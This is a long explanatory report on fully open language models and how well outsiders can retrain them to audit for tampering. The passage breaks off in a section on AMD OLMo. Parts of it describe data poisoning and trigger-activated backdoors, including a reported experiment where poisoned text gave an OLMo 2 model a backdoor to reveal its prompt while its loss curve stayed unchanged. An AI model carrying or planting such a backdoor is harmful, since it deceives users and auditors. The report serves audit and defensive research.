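# Fully open language models as tests of reproducible training: who has retrained them, and what an auditor gains

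## What is a fully open language model, and what does it mean to reproduce one?

A language model is a program that reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model often has billions of them.

Many developers publish only a model's weights. A few also publish the training data, the training code and a record of the training run, which makes the model a *fully open model*. The best known are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI; OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration; and the models of the LLM360 project. An outsider can, at least in principle, repeat the training of such a model and check whether the result is the same. The question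 is how closely a second run can match the first, and what someone who suspects tampering can learn from the comparison.

### How training works

The first and longest part of training is pretraining. It starts from random weights. Software cuts a large collection of text into tokens, arranges them in passages of fixed length and feeds the passages to the model in groups, or batches. For each token the model gives a probability on the basis of the tokens before it, and the software computes the loss, which is the average over the batch of

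−log p(token | preceding tokens).

The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. The software then calculates how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which completes one step. With batches of 1,000 passages of 2,000 tokens each, a run of 100,000 steps covers 200 billion tokens.

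If w(t) stands for the weights after t steps, a step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) · u(t).

Here η(t) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift and usually rises and then falls on a fixed schedule. u(t) comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into shifts. The usual optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, so u(t) depends on the current batch and the batches before it. The final weights therefore depend on the starting weights and on the *data order*, the exact sequence in which the model processes the training text. A random-number generator normally sets the starting weights and shuffles the text, and the *seed* is the number that determines its output.

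Here, a *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights that developers save at a given step during training. Resuming a run exactly requires the whole *training state*, which is the weights plus the optimizer's stored values, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place in the data. Anyone who has the training state at one checkpoint can attempt a *replay*, which means rerunning a short stretch of training from there and comparing the result with the next released checkpoint.

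Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, human preferences or automatically scored tasks. Post-training has its own data, code and random choices, so a developer can be open about the base model without disclosing how it trained the assistant.

### Levels of release

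At the closed end, a developer offers a model only through an API, an interface that lets users send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Outsiders never get a copy of the model, and the developer can withdraw it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, recall that many research teams relied on OpenAI's davinci models until OpenAI retired them, which put the reproducibility of a large body of work in doubt.

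An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download but whose training data or code the developer withholds. A downloaded copy of the weights does not change. Llama 2 is the standard example. Meta called it open source, but shared the weights through a consent form and described the training text as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed 40 text generators whose makers called them open, and found that roughly the bottom third came with weights and little else.

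Some developers also release the training code. An outsider can then read how the training loop works and run it on other text, but cannot repeat the original run without the original text. Repeating it becomes possible only when the developer releases the data and the record of the run as well.

Even at that top level, some training text cannot be fully traced. The essay *Open and Shut* praises OLMo but notes that Ai2 used other developers' models to prepare some of its training text, including Alibaba's Qwen for mathematics and OpenAI's GPT-4 for reasoning traces. This does not affect a rerun as long as the release includes the resulting text. But an auditor who wants to know why that text reads as it does can trace it only as far as those models, whose own training data outsiders have not seen.

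### Where the standards draw the line on data

Open-source AI has no agreed definition. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) calls the question unsettled and proposes that European funders use one existing standard as a minimum and reward developers who meet stricter ones. The standards differ mainly on whether developers must share the training data.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sets the strictest standard in the top class of its scheme, which ranks releases in three classes according to which of seventeen components the developer provides. Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and some documents, including a data card that summarises the training data. White and colleagues say this falls short of what full reproducibility needs. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, evaluation and use, but not the training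 data. Class I, "Open Science", also requires the datasets, the code that prepared them, and checkpoints from key intermediate stages, with optimizer states and log files. The datasets may carry any licence or none, whereas the code, the weights and the documents need open licences.

Class I requires almost everything needed to rerun training. A developer may link to curated raw datasets instead of supplying the files, as long as the preprocessing code is included, but links can stop working. The seventeen components do not include the seed or the data order, although the training code may fix both. Records of software versions are recommended but not required. Developers also classify their own releases, and the scheme relies on the community to dispute false claims.

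The Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source software licences, publishes *The Open Source AI Definition*. Version 1.0 requires developers to release a model's weights together with the code and "data information" behind them. Data information is a description of the training data, and the dispute was about whether a description is enough. BigDATAwire (2024) quoted the Initiative's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, on the "difficult journey" to the final text and "the occasional heated exchange".

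The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four kinds and sets out the developer's duties for each. The developer must release data that anyone may copy and reshare. For public data that others can inspect while it stays online, and for data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee, the developer must say in full where to get it. Data that the developer cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, needs only a detailed description. Kalra (2025), in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, says the definition requires only documentation, not raw datasets. That summary is slightly too loose, because developers must still share the data they can, but a model can indeed meet the definition while part of its training text remains unavailable. Kalra reads the European Union's AI Act in the same way, as requiring only a summary of the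 training data.

The Initiative's reasons are mostly legal. *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a post it wrote while the definition was still a draft, noted that the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, was taken down after an allegation of copyright infringement, though sharing it appeared to be lawful in Japan. If sharing the dataset were compulsory, it would be unclear whether Pythia was open source only in Japan or had stopped being open source on the day of the takedown. The post also pointed to training methods in which no single dataset is ever assembled. These are fair objections to making the dataset a condition of the name "open source", but anyone who wants to repeat a training run still lacks the text.

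Licences also cause confusion. When volunteers tried the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, T5 and two LLM360 models (Amber and CrystalCoder) passed, while BLOOM would probably have passed under different licence terms. White and colleagues also do not call BLOOM "open", because its licence restricts certain uses. They distinguish *openness*, which concerns licences, from *completeness*, which concerns what the developer has published. Completeness should matter far more to an auditor, because a licence clause against harmful uses does not stop anyone from comparing two sets of weights. Judgements of completeness can also change. The Initiative's earlier post listed Falcon, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, among the models that would fail under any licence because they lacked data information. The later answers list it among those that would probably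 pass with a better licence.

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index, which grades models feature by feature instead of drawing a single line between open and closed. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who lead the index, argue that openness, like press freedom, comes in degrees and has several parts. As of August 2026, the index rates twelve features as open, partial or closed. Five concern availability (the base model's data and weights, the end-user model's data and weights, and the training code), six concern documentation, and one concerns licences. According to the scoring guide, reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *main-database* page, base-model data is open only if all its sources are open, and partial if some are.

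In their 2024 paper, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse gave a model one point for each open feature, half a point for each partially open one and none for each closed one, weighting all features equally for simplicity. They added that a user who cares about training data might weight it more heavily. An auditor should do so, because with equal weights a model that was open on eleven of today's twelve features and closed only on base-model data would score 11 out of 12, even though nobody could retrain it. None of the twelve features covers seeds, data order or intermediate checkpoints.

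The type of evidence behind a rating also varies. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry covers a model released in December 2025. Its evidence for the training data is links to the datasets, while its evidence for the hardware is a conference paper from 2024. A high rank in the index is a good reason to examine a release, but it does not establish that the release contains enough to rerun the training.

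### Three grades of reproduction

People use "reproduce" for at least three different achievements, and much confusion about fully open models comes from running them together.

An *exact reproduction* is a rerun that ends in the same weights, bit for bit. Two parties can check for one by comparing *hashes*, which are short fingerprints of a file that change if any part of the file changes. For example, a university group would have exactly reproduced a Pythia model if it retrained the model on the published data, in the published order and with the original seed, and its final weights had the same hash as EleutherAI's.

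An *equivalent reproduction* reruns the same recipe on the same data and gets results within normal run-to-run variation. If the university group used a new seed, its weights would differ from EleutherAI's almost everywhere, but the reproduction would still be equivalent if its loss and test scores differed from the original's by no more than those of two *honest runs* differ from each other. An honest run is one that its developers carried out as the published record says, with nothing added or altered. Judging equivalence therefore requires measuring how much honest runs vary, which is unnecessary for exact reproduction.

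An *adapted retraining* is a new training run that reuses released code or data but changes the recipe, the data or the amount of training. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of a developer who takes an open system, drops the training data that is not public, and trains a new system on the rest. Such a run can show that the code works and that the recipe is worth using. It is weak evidence about the original weights, because any difference between the two models may come from the change.

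The standards do not distinguish these grades. In its draft, the Initiative wanted a skilled person to be able to "recreate a substantially equivalent system using the same or similar data". Retraining on the same data could be an equivalent reproduction, while using similar data makes it an adapted retraining. The draft's aim is reasonable for people who want to build on a model, but anyone checking the model itself must distinguish the two.

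### What an auditor hopes to gain

In this report, an auditor is any party outside the development team who checks a model for tampering. *Tampering* is any undisclosed change to data, code, random choices or weights intended to alter the model's behaviour. One method is *poisoning*, which means planting text in the training data to give the model unwanted behaviour. That behaviour may be a *backdoor*, which appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the *trigger*. For example, a model with a backdoor might normally write sound code but insert a security hole when a request contains a certain odd phrase.

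An auditor who has only a model's weights can run the model, test it and examine its internal workings. This may well reveal a problem, but it cannot prove that there is none. The weights are a long list of numbers with no record of the training text, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call them the most inscrutable part of a system. Tests cannot cover every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers of just five tokens. A clean set of tests therefore shows only that the inputs tested did not trigger bad behaviour. If a test does find bad behaviour, the auditor cannot tell from the weights alone whether somebody put it there or the model picked it up from ordinary text.

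A public recipe seems to offer a way around these problems, because an auditor can rerun it and compare the results. *Open and Shut* describes the ideal in terms of public access, as a model that any team can build from scratch given the corpus, the software and the computing resources. An auditor wants the same ability for the narrower purpose of checking the released model. Programmers already check ordinary software this way, by compiling the public source code independently and confirming that the result is identical to the distributed program. The Open Source Initiative cites the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, as a program that people can reliably rebuild, and contrasts it with AI models, whose training even their creators find hard to replicate.

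If the rerun gives identical weights, the auditor knows that the published recipe produces the released file, and that nobody added extra data during the run or edited the weights afterwards. The match does not show that the recipe itself is trustworthy, because text that an attacker planted in the published data would affect both models in the same way. If the weights differ, the cause could be tampering, a gap in the published record or ordinary variation between honest runs, and the auditor needs evidence beyond the weights to tell which.

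## What do these projects release, and what do they hold back?

Every project below publishes its final weights and at least some of its training code. They differ far more in how much they release of the training text, the order in which the model processed it, and the training state, which are the items a rerun or replay needs.

### BLOOM and Pythia

In 2022 BigScience released BLOOM, a family of base models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest processed about 366 billion tokens from ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience also published the logs of that run, but few checkpoints. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports eight checkpoints for the BLOOM model with the fewest. For that model, a replay from one checkpoint to the next would repeat roughly an eighth of the run.

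EleutherAI designed Pythia to give researchers a much finer record of training. Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed, which makes 16 models. Each model processed 299.9 billion tokens, at about 2.1 million tokens a step (1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens). EleutherAI saved the weights at the start and every 1,000 steps after that, plus ten extra times in the first 512 steps, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model.

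Pythia's release also includes the order of the training data. Biderman and colleagues supplied the tokenized text and a script that rebuilds the batches, so anyone can read what the model processed at a given step. The Pile comes to 334 billion tokens with Pythia's vocabulary, but the models trained on the full version stopped at 299.9 billion, so about a tenth of the text may never have reached them. An auditor who found a suspicious document in the Pile therefore could not tell from the dataset alone whether a Pythia model had trained on it. With the data order, the auditor can place the document between two checkpoints, leaving aside the errors that users later found in Pythia's records.

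### LLM360, Ai2 and newer projects

LLM360 started in December 2023 with Amber, a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. It published 360 checkpoints and arranged the training text in the order the model processed it. K2 followed in 2024, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. LLM360's *K2-V1* collection on Hugging Face contains the base model, a chat version, a data repository and two repositories labelled "Spike", presumably from moments when the loss jumped. These should help an auditor, because a run that needed intervention may not follow the simple recipe in a paper.

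Ai2 released its first OLMo models in early 2024. Weights & Biases' *Allen Institute for AI Releases OLMo* lists four variants with 7 billion parameters and one with 1 billion, each trained on at least 2 trillion tokens and published with the full training data, logs and more than 500 checkpoints. The data came from Dolma, a collection that Ai2 assembled and distributes. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page, the next generation used up to 5 trillion tokens for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and up to 6 trillion for the 32-billion one.

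Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* quotes Ai2's claim to have released "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency" and concludes that an outsider could retrain the models from scratch. Only retraining them can confirm that nothing is missing. Olmo 3.1 keeps Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model and changes the post-training.

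Users have been able to download the weights, at least. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) reports downloading models from OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 in late September and early October 2026, and recording a hash for each version. The downloads included separate versions saved after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and at the end of post-training. Nobody had to request access. The downloads did not include the training data. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* card names Dolma 3 for pretraining and a collection called Dolci for post-training. It also says that Ai2 is releasing all code, checkpoints and logs, but marks the logs "coming soon".

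Several newer projects take a similar approach. In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, which has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers supply scripts that rebuild the training text from public sources, so a rerun depends on those sources staying online and unchanged. Marin, a project led from Stanford University, publicly records its experiments as they run, and trained its first 8-billion-parameter model on 12.7 trillion tokens. The chip maker AMD, which had earlier trained its own version of a small OLMo model, has released Instella-MoE.

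### K2 Horizon at launch and two months later

K2 Horizon is the largest of these releases, but its files fall well short of what was announced. Its developer, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), now runs the LLM360 line and is part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The institute had already described the model's predecessor, *K2-V2* (2025), as "360-open". For K2-Think-V2, an assistant built on K2-V2, the European Open Source AI Index gives the same link as evidence for both the base model's data and the assistant's, so users must work out which files belong to which stage.

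The six K2 Horizon models were released on 3 September 2026. They range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, and the largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 23 billion of its parameters for any one token. MBZUAI (2026) announced that every model came with weights, code, training data and methodology. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters (via CNA) that the release also included intermediate checkpoints and that researchers could retrace the development and reproduce the results.

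The model cards, the description pages that accompany the files, described a more limited release. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* card stated that only the final checkpoint was out, and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B* card said the same of the second-largest model. IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* card described the available version of the 32-billion-parameter model as a first-stage checkpoint, so even that model's final weights had yet to be released. Only the card for the 7-billion-parameter model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*, described the checkpoints, data, recipe and code as already public.

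Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, an article for the German technology site KIberblick, tried the links on 4 September. The two datasets named in the cards, one for pretraining and one for the later mid-training stage, returned error 401, which means the visitor lacks authorisation. Neither was among the 17 datasets that IFM had made public. The 7-billion-parameter model's card therefore did not lead to its training data that day, despite the claim that the data was public. Cornelißen described this as an announcement made before delivery, not as fraud.

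By November IFM had a much fuller list. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), links to 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data in five collections. The developers compiled the list themselves, and Cornelißen's test predates it. But it is more detailed than most, with a separate link for each checkpoint in training order, and an auditor can use it to see what is still missing.

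The largest gap is the data from the later stages of training. After pretraining, the 375-billion-parameter model went through mid-training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and then through post-training, which included 330 billion tokens of example answers. Together these tokens are about 13 per cent of the 17.3 trillion in pretraining, mid-training and example answers. For both later stages, *K2-Horizon* offers the pipelines (the programs that made the data) and says that users can regenerate the data with them. Where a pipeline samples text from a language model, the regenerated text is unlikely to match the original word for word, because sampling involves random choices. Reproducing the final model exactly would require the original files. Cornelißen reports that at launch IFM promised training data *or* data recipes, which allowed it to release only the pipelines.

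Even the pretraining data may be incomplete. The five collections cover web text, mathematics, code, instruction-style examples and a mixed group that includes planning and games. The report also has sections on text from public sources and on multilingual text, but its list of datasets has no separate entry for either. They may be inside the five collections, or users may have to get them from their original publishers. The total size, 21.6 terabytes, is about one byte for each of the 22 trillion tokens used to train four of the six models, but a token of English is usually about four characters long. Compression and repeated use of the same text could explain the difference, but an auditor would need to rebuild the full mixture and count its tokens to be sure.

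The logs have small gaps. The report's timeline has no logged duration for the first round of mathematics training in the 0.9-billion-parameter model's post-training; the next stage started from that round's checkpoint. The developers say that two pairs of models trained on identical batches, which implies that they could control data order precisely. Their list of released items has no separate entry for data order, so an auditor would have to recover it from the training code and settings.

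### Olmicro

Ai2's newest suite is much smaller and modelled on Pythia. *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, presents five base models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 pretrained them on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on model size, then trained each one on another 200 billion tokens in two shorter stages. It saved 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across the five models, usually one every 1,000 steps.

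Rerunning Olmicro also takes little compute by current standards. Ai2 says that pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors, and that training the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. A university group could plausibly afford to pretrain the smallest model.

Ai2 lists the training data among the items it is releasing. The links at the top of the announcement lead to the technical report, the models and the code, but not to a dataset. The data may well be available through the code repository, since Ai2 has published its earlier datasets. Even so, K2 Horizon's launch is a reason for an auditor to download the files before relying on Ai2's claim.

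The table compares the main releases as their developers describe them. The K2 Horizon entry is as of November 2026. M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining data | Data order | Checkpoints | Training state | Logs | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 560M–176B | 366B for the largest | ROOTS, released in part | — | 8 for the model with fewest | — | yes | base models |
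| Pythia (2023) | 70M–12B | 299.9B | the Pile, since taken down | yes, with a script to rebuild batches | 154 per model | — | — | base models |
| Amber (2023) | 7B | 1.3T | yes | yes | 360 | — | yes | — |
| K2 (2024) | 65B | 1.4T | yes | — | yes | — | — | — |
| OLMo (2024) | 1B, 7B | at least 2T | Dolma | yes, with a lookup tool | over 500 per model | yes | yes | — |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B–32B | up to 5T or 6T | yes | — | yes | — | — | yes |
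| Olmo 3 and 3.1 (2025) | 7B, 32B | about 6T | Dolma 3 | — | yes | — | — | Dolci |
| Apertus (2025) | 8B, 70B | 15T | scripts to rebuild it | — | yes | — | — | — |
| Marin (2025) | 8B | 12.7T | yes | — | — | — | yes | — |
| K2 Horizon (2026) | 0.9B–375B | 5T–22T in pretraining | 21.6 terabytes in five collections | no separate entry | 380 in total | not listed | 58 runs | pipelines, not files |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275M–2.7B | 0.4T–5.1T in pretraining | announced as open | — | 1,707 in total | — | — | base models |

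### Training text that is no longer available, or never was

The most widely studied of these suites has the least secure access to its training data. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues named free public availability as the first advantage of the Pile, but the takedown that the Open Source Initiative described has since ended that availability. The dispute centred on Books3, a part of the Pile made up of pirated books. Others still hold copies, but using one carries a legal risk that varies by country, and an auditor would have to show that the copy matches the text EleutherAI used.

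Pythia's pretokenized files avoid some of the technical difficulty because they store the text in the form the model processed. They don't remove the legal difficulty, since anyone with the vocabulary can turn the tokens back into text. They are also useful only while someone hosts them. An auditor who cannot get the complete files could train without the disputed books, but that would be an adapted retraining.

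From the start, BigScience was cautious about releasing ROOTS. Biderman and colleagues considered using it for Pythia, but it was not yet public when they began training. BigScience then released only a large initial subset, because parts of the collection came from sources with their own terms. Without the rest, an outsider can only do an adapted retraining of BLOOM, however complete its logs and code may be. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls BLOOM "open-access" but OLMo "completely open-source", and the difference in their data releases supports that distinction.

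Dolma is in a better position because Ai2, which trained the models, also distributes the text. However, Dolma has several versions, and an auditor must use the one the model was trained on, since text that Ai2 later added or filtered out would make a rerun differ from the original.

Nvidia's Nemotron models are on the border between open-weight and fully open. Nvidia has published trillions of tokens of training text along with weights and recipes. For Nemotron 3, it promised to release all the data it has the right to redistribute, but not the rest. K2 Horizon's developers class Nemotron 3 Ultra as an open-weight model, which is correct under the definition used here. The published data is valuable for training a new model but much less useful for detecting tampering, because an attacker with a choice would plant text in the part that outsiders never see.

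### Checkpoints without training state

Developers mention training state far less often than checkpoints, although an exact replay needs it. Size is one likely reason. Adam, the optimizer that Biderman and colleagues used for Pythia, keeps two running averages for every weight. In a common setup, each average takes four bytes, the training software also keeps a four-byte copy of the weight, and the published weight takes two bytes. A model with 12 billion parameters then needs 24 gigabytes for its published weights and another 144 gigabytes for the averages and weight copies. Storing this extra data for 154 checkpoints of the model would take about 22 terabytes.

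Ai2 included the optimizer values for the first OLMo models. Its code repository describes checkpoint folders with separate files for the weights, the optimizer and the training state, and provides a tool for looking up the tokens in any batch. K2 Horizon's list of released items mentions final weights, checkpoints, logs, data and code, but not optimizer values. The strictest class of the Model Openness Framework requires optimizer values, so even a release as large as K2 Horizon may not qualify.

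Ai2 says researchers can use the Olmicro checkpoints to resume training. This suggests that the training state is available but doesn't establish it, because anyone can resume from the weights alone by restarting the optimizer's averages from zero. The new run would be usable for research, but its first steps would differ from the original's even on the same batches, so it would be a poor test of whether the next published checkpoint came from the training Ai2 describes.

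Pythia's developers, Biderman and colleagues, used the saved state to retrain the last 7 per cent and the last 21 per cent of some runs with most of the pronouns changed to feminine forms. This reduced gender bias on the benchmark they were targeting. An auditor could use the same method with the text unchanged, as long as the files needed to continue from where the retraining starts are public.

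### Text from models with unpublished training data

Some of the published text was written by closed or open-weight language models. Ai2, for example, used Qwen for mathematics and GPT-4 for reasoning traces. Developers depend on such models most in post-training, where they often use distillation, which trains the new model to imitate answers written by a stronger "teacher" model. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, one of Olmo's developers says that most of their post-training data in the early stages is produced this way.

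Pretraining data now also includes a lot of machine-written text. K2 Horizon's developers say that roughly 10 trillion of their 22 trillion pretraining tokens, or about 45 per cent, are synthetic. They also released the pipelines that produced this text, and rightly say that open releases rarely disclose this part of development. An outsider can use the pipelines to see how the developers instructed the generating models, but not necessarily what text those models were trained on.

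Critics can fairly say that training on examples from a closed teacher model breaks full openness. If a fully open model writes insecure code in some situation, and an auditor traces the behavior to those examples, the auditor can't trace it any further. Once the developer withdraws the teacher, as OpenAI did with its davinci models, nobody can recreate the examples from scratch either.

A closed model's influence is harder to detect when it filters training data than when it writes the data. Suppose a developer uses a closed model to score a billion web pages for quality and keeps the top tenth. If the model has a hidden bias against articles that criticise a certain company, those articles disappear. A search of the published data would find nothing wrong, because no sentence was planted there. An auditor would need the rejected pages or the scores to discover the bias, and a release of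 only the final training text includes neither.

The reply is that the text is public, whoever wrote it. The result of a training run depends on the tokens, not on whether a person, Qwen or GPT-4 produced them. An auditor with the final files can read and search every example and repeat the training. Human text has unexplained origins too. Nobody asks people who write web pages to publish everything they have read, and some of them may want to influence a model.

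The reply is right about reproduction, but the critics are right to question whether the recipe itself deserves trust. A single teacher model may generate millions of examples, so a hidden flaw in it can spread through the data in a way that one web author's quirks cannot.

The reply also requires the developer to publish the text itself. It works for Ai2's collections to the extent that they contain the generated and filtered text. It works less well for K2 Horizon's mid-training and post-training, where the release provides pipelines instead of files. If those pipelines call a model that later changes or disappears, an outsider can't recreate the original text or a fair sample of what the same process would have produced.

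Developers could avoid the problem by using only fully open models as teachers. An auditor could then follow the chain further back, but the resulting model would probably be worse, since developers choose teachers that are stronger than the model they are training. It would be easier to keep every generated example, label it with the exact model and instructions that produced it, and publish the filter's scores along with the text it rejected. An auditor still could not explain the teacher's behaviour, but could identify the teacher's examples, remove them and train again to see what changes.

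## Has any outside group retrained one of these models?

Several outside groups have trained models with the code and data that these projects released, but none is known to have repeated a published run unchanged. Two groups trained an OLMo model on its data in the original order but deliberately replaced some of the text. The others changed the recipe, the data or the length of training. The closest attempt at an unchanged rerun came from a team that included a researcher at EleutherAI, and the resulting model did not match the original.

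### The verification claim in Pythia's README

In a March 2025 copy of the README from Pythia's GitHub repository, hosted by Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI states that all results in the Pythia paper have been "independently verified by at least one other lab". EleutherAI does not link to a report or describe the check there, and the lab remains unidentified.

The claim is about the paper's results, and another lab could verify most of them without training anything, by downloading the published weights, running the same benchmarks and comparing the scores. The main exception is the experiment with feminine pronouns. To repeat it in full, a lab would have to do some training, but only from a late checkpoint. In the paper, Biderman and colleagues write that they ran all their evaluations themselves and released the evaluation code and raw scores, which would have made the benchmark results easy for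 another lab to check. The claim probably refers to a check of this kind, and it is not evidence that anyone retrained a Pythia model.

EleutherAI warns in the README that the current version of its testing software may not reproduce even the scores. The README has the placeholder "to-do" where it should identify the version EleutherAI had used.

The README also contains instructions for retraining, which an outside contributor with the username BaruchG expanded. A user downloads the deduplicated Pile in tokenized form, merges the files and compares the result's hash with the one EleutherAI gives. An auditor can use the same hash to check a copy of the data that came from somewhere else. The user then installs version 1.0 of GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training software, and adjusts the settings for the available processors so that each batch still has 1,024 passages.

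BaruchG may well have completed a run, since the instructions go as far as converting the weights from the final step, 143,000, and testing them on six benchmarks. EleutherAI adds that users sometimes end up with the wrong tokenizer files after conversion, which suggests that several got at least that far. But the README gives no loss or benchmark score from any of these runs.

Users have also asked for the material that a comparison would need. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists 100 entries. One is a request for more detail on reproducing training runs, three are requests for training losses or logs, and two concern the data order. None of the titles mentions a rerun that matched or missed a published loss curve, although a user could have reported one in the comments. Anyone who retrained a model might also struggle to find the right curve, because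 the README links only seven of the 16 models to EleutherAI's published logs, in what EleutherAI calls a "rough and partial correspondence".

### Two reruns of Pythia-160M

The closest known attempt at an exact reproduction came from research on another topic. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied how one language model can pick up a preference from another through apparently unrelated data. They needed a copy of Pythia-160M trained on their own equipment to compare with other models they had trained there. Tang and Anand work outside EleutherAI, but Paulo, who did the retraining, works there, so this was not an outside rerun.

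Paulo trained the model twice, each time with the original seed for the starting weights and the original data order. Both runs used the original batch size and lasted the full 143,000 steps. Paulo used one machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors, whereas EleutherAI had used 32 processors.

One of the two runs used GPT-NeoX 1.0, as the README recommends. Tang and colleagues used their main experiment to compare the resulting model with the original. They trained a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers. They then measured how much more likely the student had become to name that animal as its favourite.

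The preference passes most strongly when teacher and student start as copies of the same model. In 97 per cent of such trials with Pythia models, the student's preference ended up stronger than that of every control student, and the median rise was 35 percentage points. When the two models had the same starting weights but had processed the training text in different orders, the figures were 47 per cent and 6 points. The preference passed between the rerun and the original Pythia-160M only about as well as between models with different data orders. By this test the two were no more alike than those models, even though they had processed the same text in the same order from the same starting weights.

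The rerun was therefore not an exact reproduction, but it may have been an equivalent one. The retrained model's ability to pass a preference to a copy of itself developed during training much as the original's had. Tang and colleagues did not test for equivalence because their experiment did not require it.

The other run used a newer version of GPT-NeoX and differed more from the original. The team later found that the two versions lower the learning rate on different schedules. Summed over all steps, the learning rate was about 6 per cent higher in the newer version, which made the run an adapted retraining by accident. The README specifies version 1.0, so anyone who follows it will avoid this particular mistake. But a researcher at the organisation that built Pythia used the same seed, data and nominal settings and still changed the recipe without noticing. An outsider who finds a mismatch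 should therefore suspect an error of this kind before suspecting tampering.

### Outside reruns of OLMo 2 with altered text

Two outside groups have followed the published training of OLMo 2 1B much more closely than building a new model requires. Both wanted to know what happens when a small part of the training text changes, so they kept the rest the same.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), of the universities of Tübingen and Vienna, trained the model from scratch. By their count it has 1.5 billion parameters. They used the first 210 billion tokens of its pretraining text, roughly 5 per cent of the about 4 trillion in Ai2's own run. They kept Ai2's learning-rate schedule for 90,000 steps, then lowered the rate to zero over another 10,000 to get a finished model. They also replaced 1.8 per cent of the tokens with material for ten experiments on topics such as memorization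 and poisoning.

On a graph, their model's loss curve is hard to tell apart from that of Ai2's model, and the two rise and fall together as the models reach harder and easier batches. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, their model scored 55.15 per cent and Ai2's scored 55.51, a difference of 36 questions. On a test of this size, each score has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, so the difference may be due to chance.

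This is the best outside evidence that the early part of OLMo 2's published record is accurate. If Ai2 had released the wrong text or the wrong order, the two curves would not have risen and fallen together. The result doesn't cover the remaining 95 per cent of pretraining, though. An auditor who compared only loss curves could also miss poisoned data. The replacement text included poisoned examples that gave the model a backdoor, which made it reveal its prompt, yet the loss curves still nearly coincided.

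The other group, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reran the last stage of the OLMo 2 1B run in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. In this stage, which follows pretraining, Ai2 trained the model on another 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Ai2 ran the stage with three different seeds, and its code repository has the settings and results. The KTH group started from the released checkpoint and its optimizer values, rebuilt the data order for one of the three seeds, and ran all 23,852 steps.

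They replaced 24,081 of the 12.2 million passages to test whether anyone can tell from a finished model that it trained on a particular document. The inserted documents made up 0.135 per cent of the tokens. The group checked the inserted passages and a sample of the unchanged ones before training and each time they resumed it. They audited the data order again after training ended, then put their model and Ai2's through Ai2's full post-training recipe.

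The KTH work shows that outsiders can resume an official run from its released training state and complete a whole stage. Because the group changed the training text, this is still an adapted retraining. The change also makes it hard to judge how well the rest of the run matched. Their model and Ai2's differed even on documents that neither had trained on, and Banaei and colleagues cannot fully separate the effect of the inserted text from that of different hardware. To do so, they would have had to rerun the stage with the original text, which would also have been an outside attempt to reproduce that stage exactly.

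### AMD OLMo

The largest known outside retraining of a fully open model is AMD OLMo. AMD (2024) based it on the architecture and training set-up of Ai2's first 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. AMD trained it from scratch on 64 of its own MI250 accelerators across 16 machines, partly to show that its hardware could handle a large training job.

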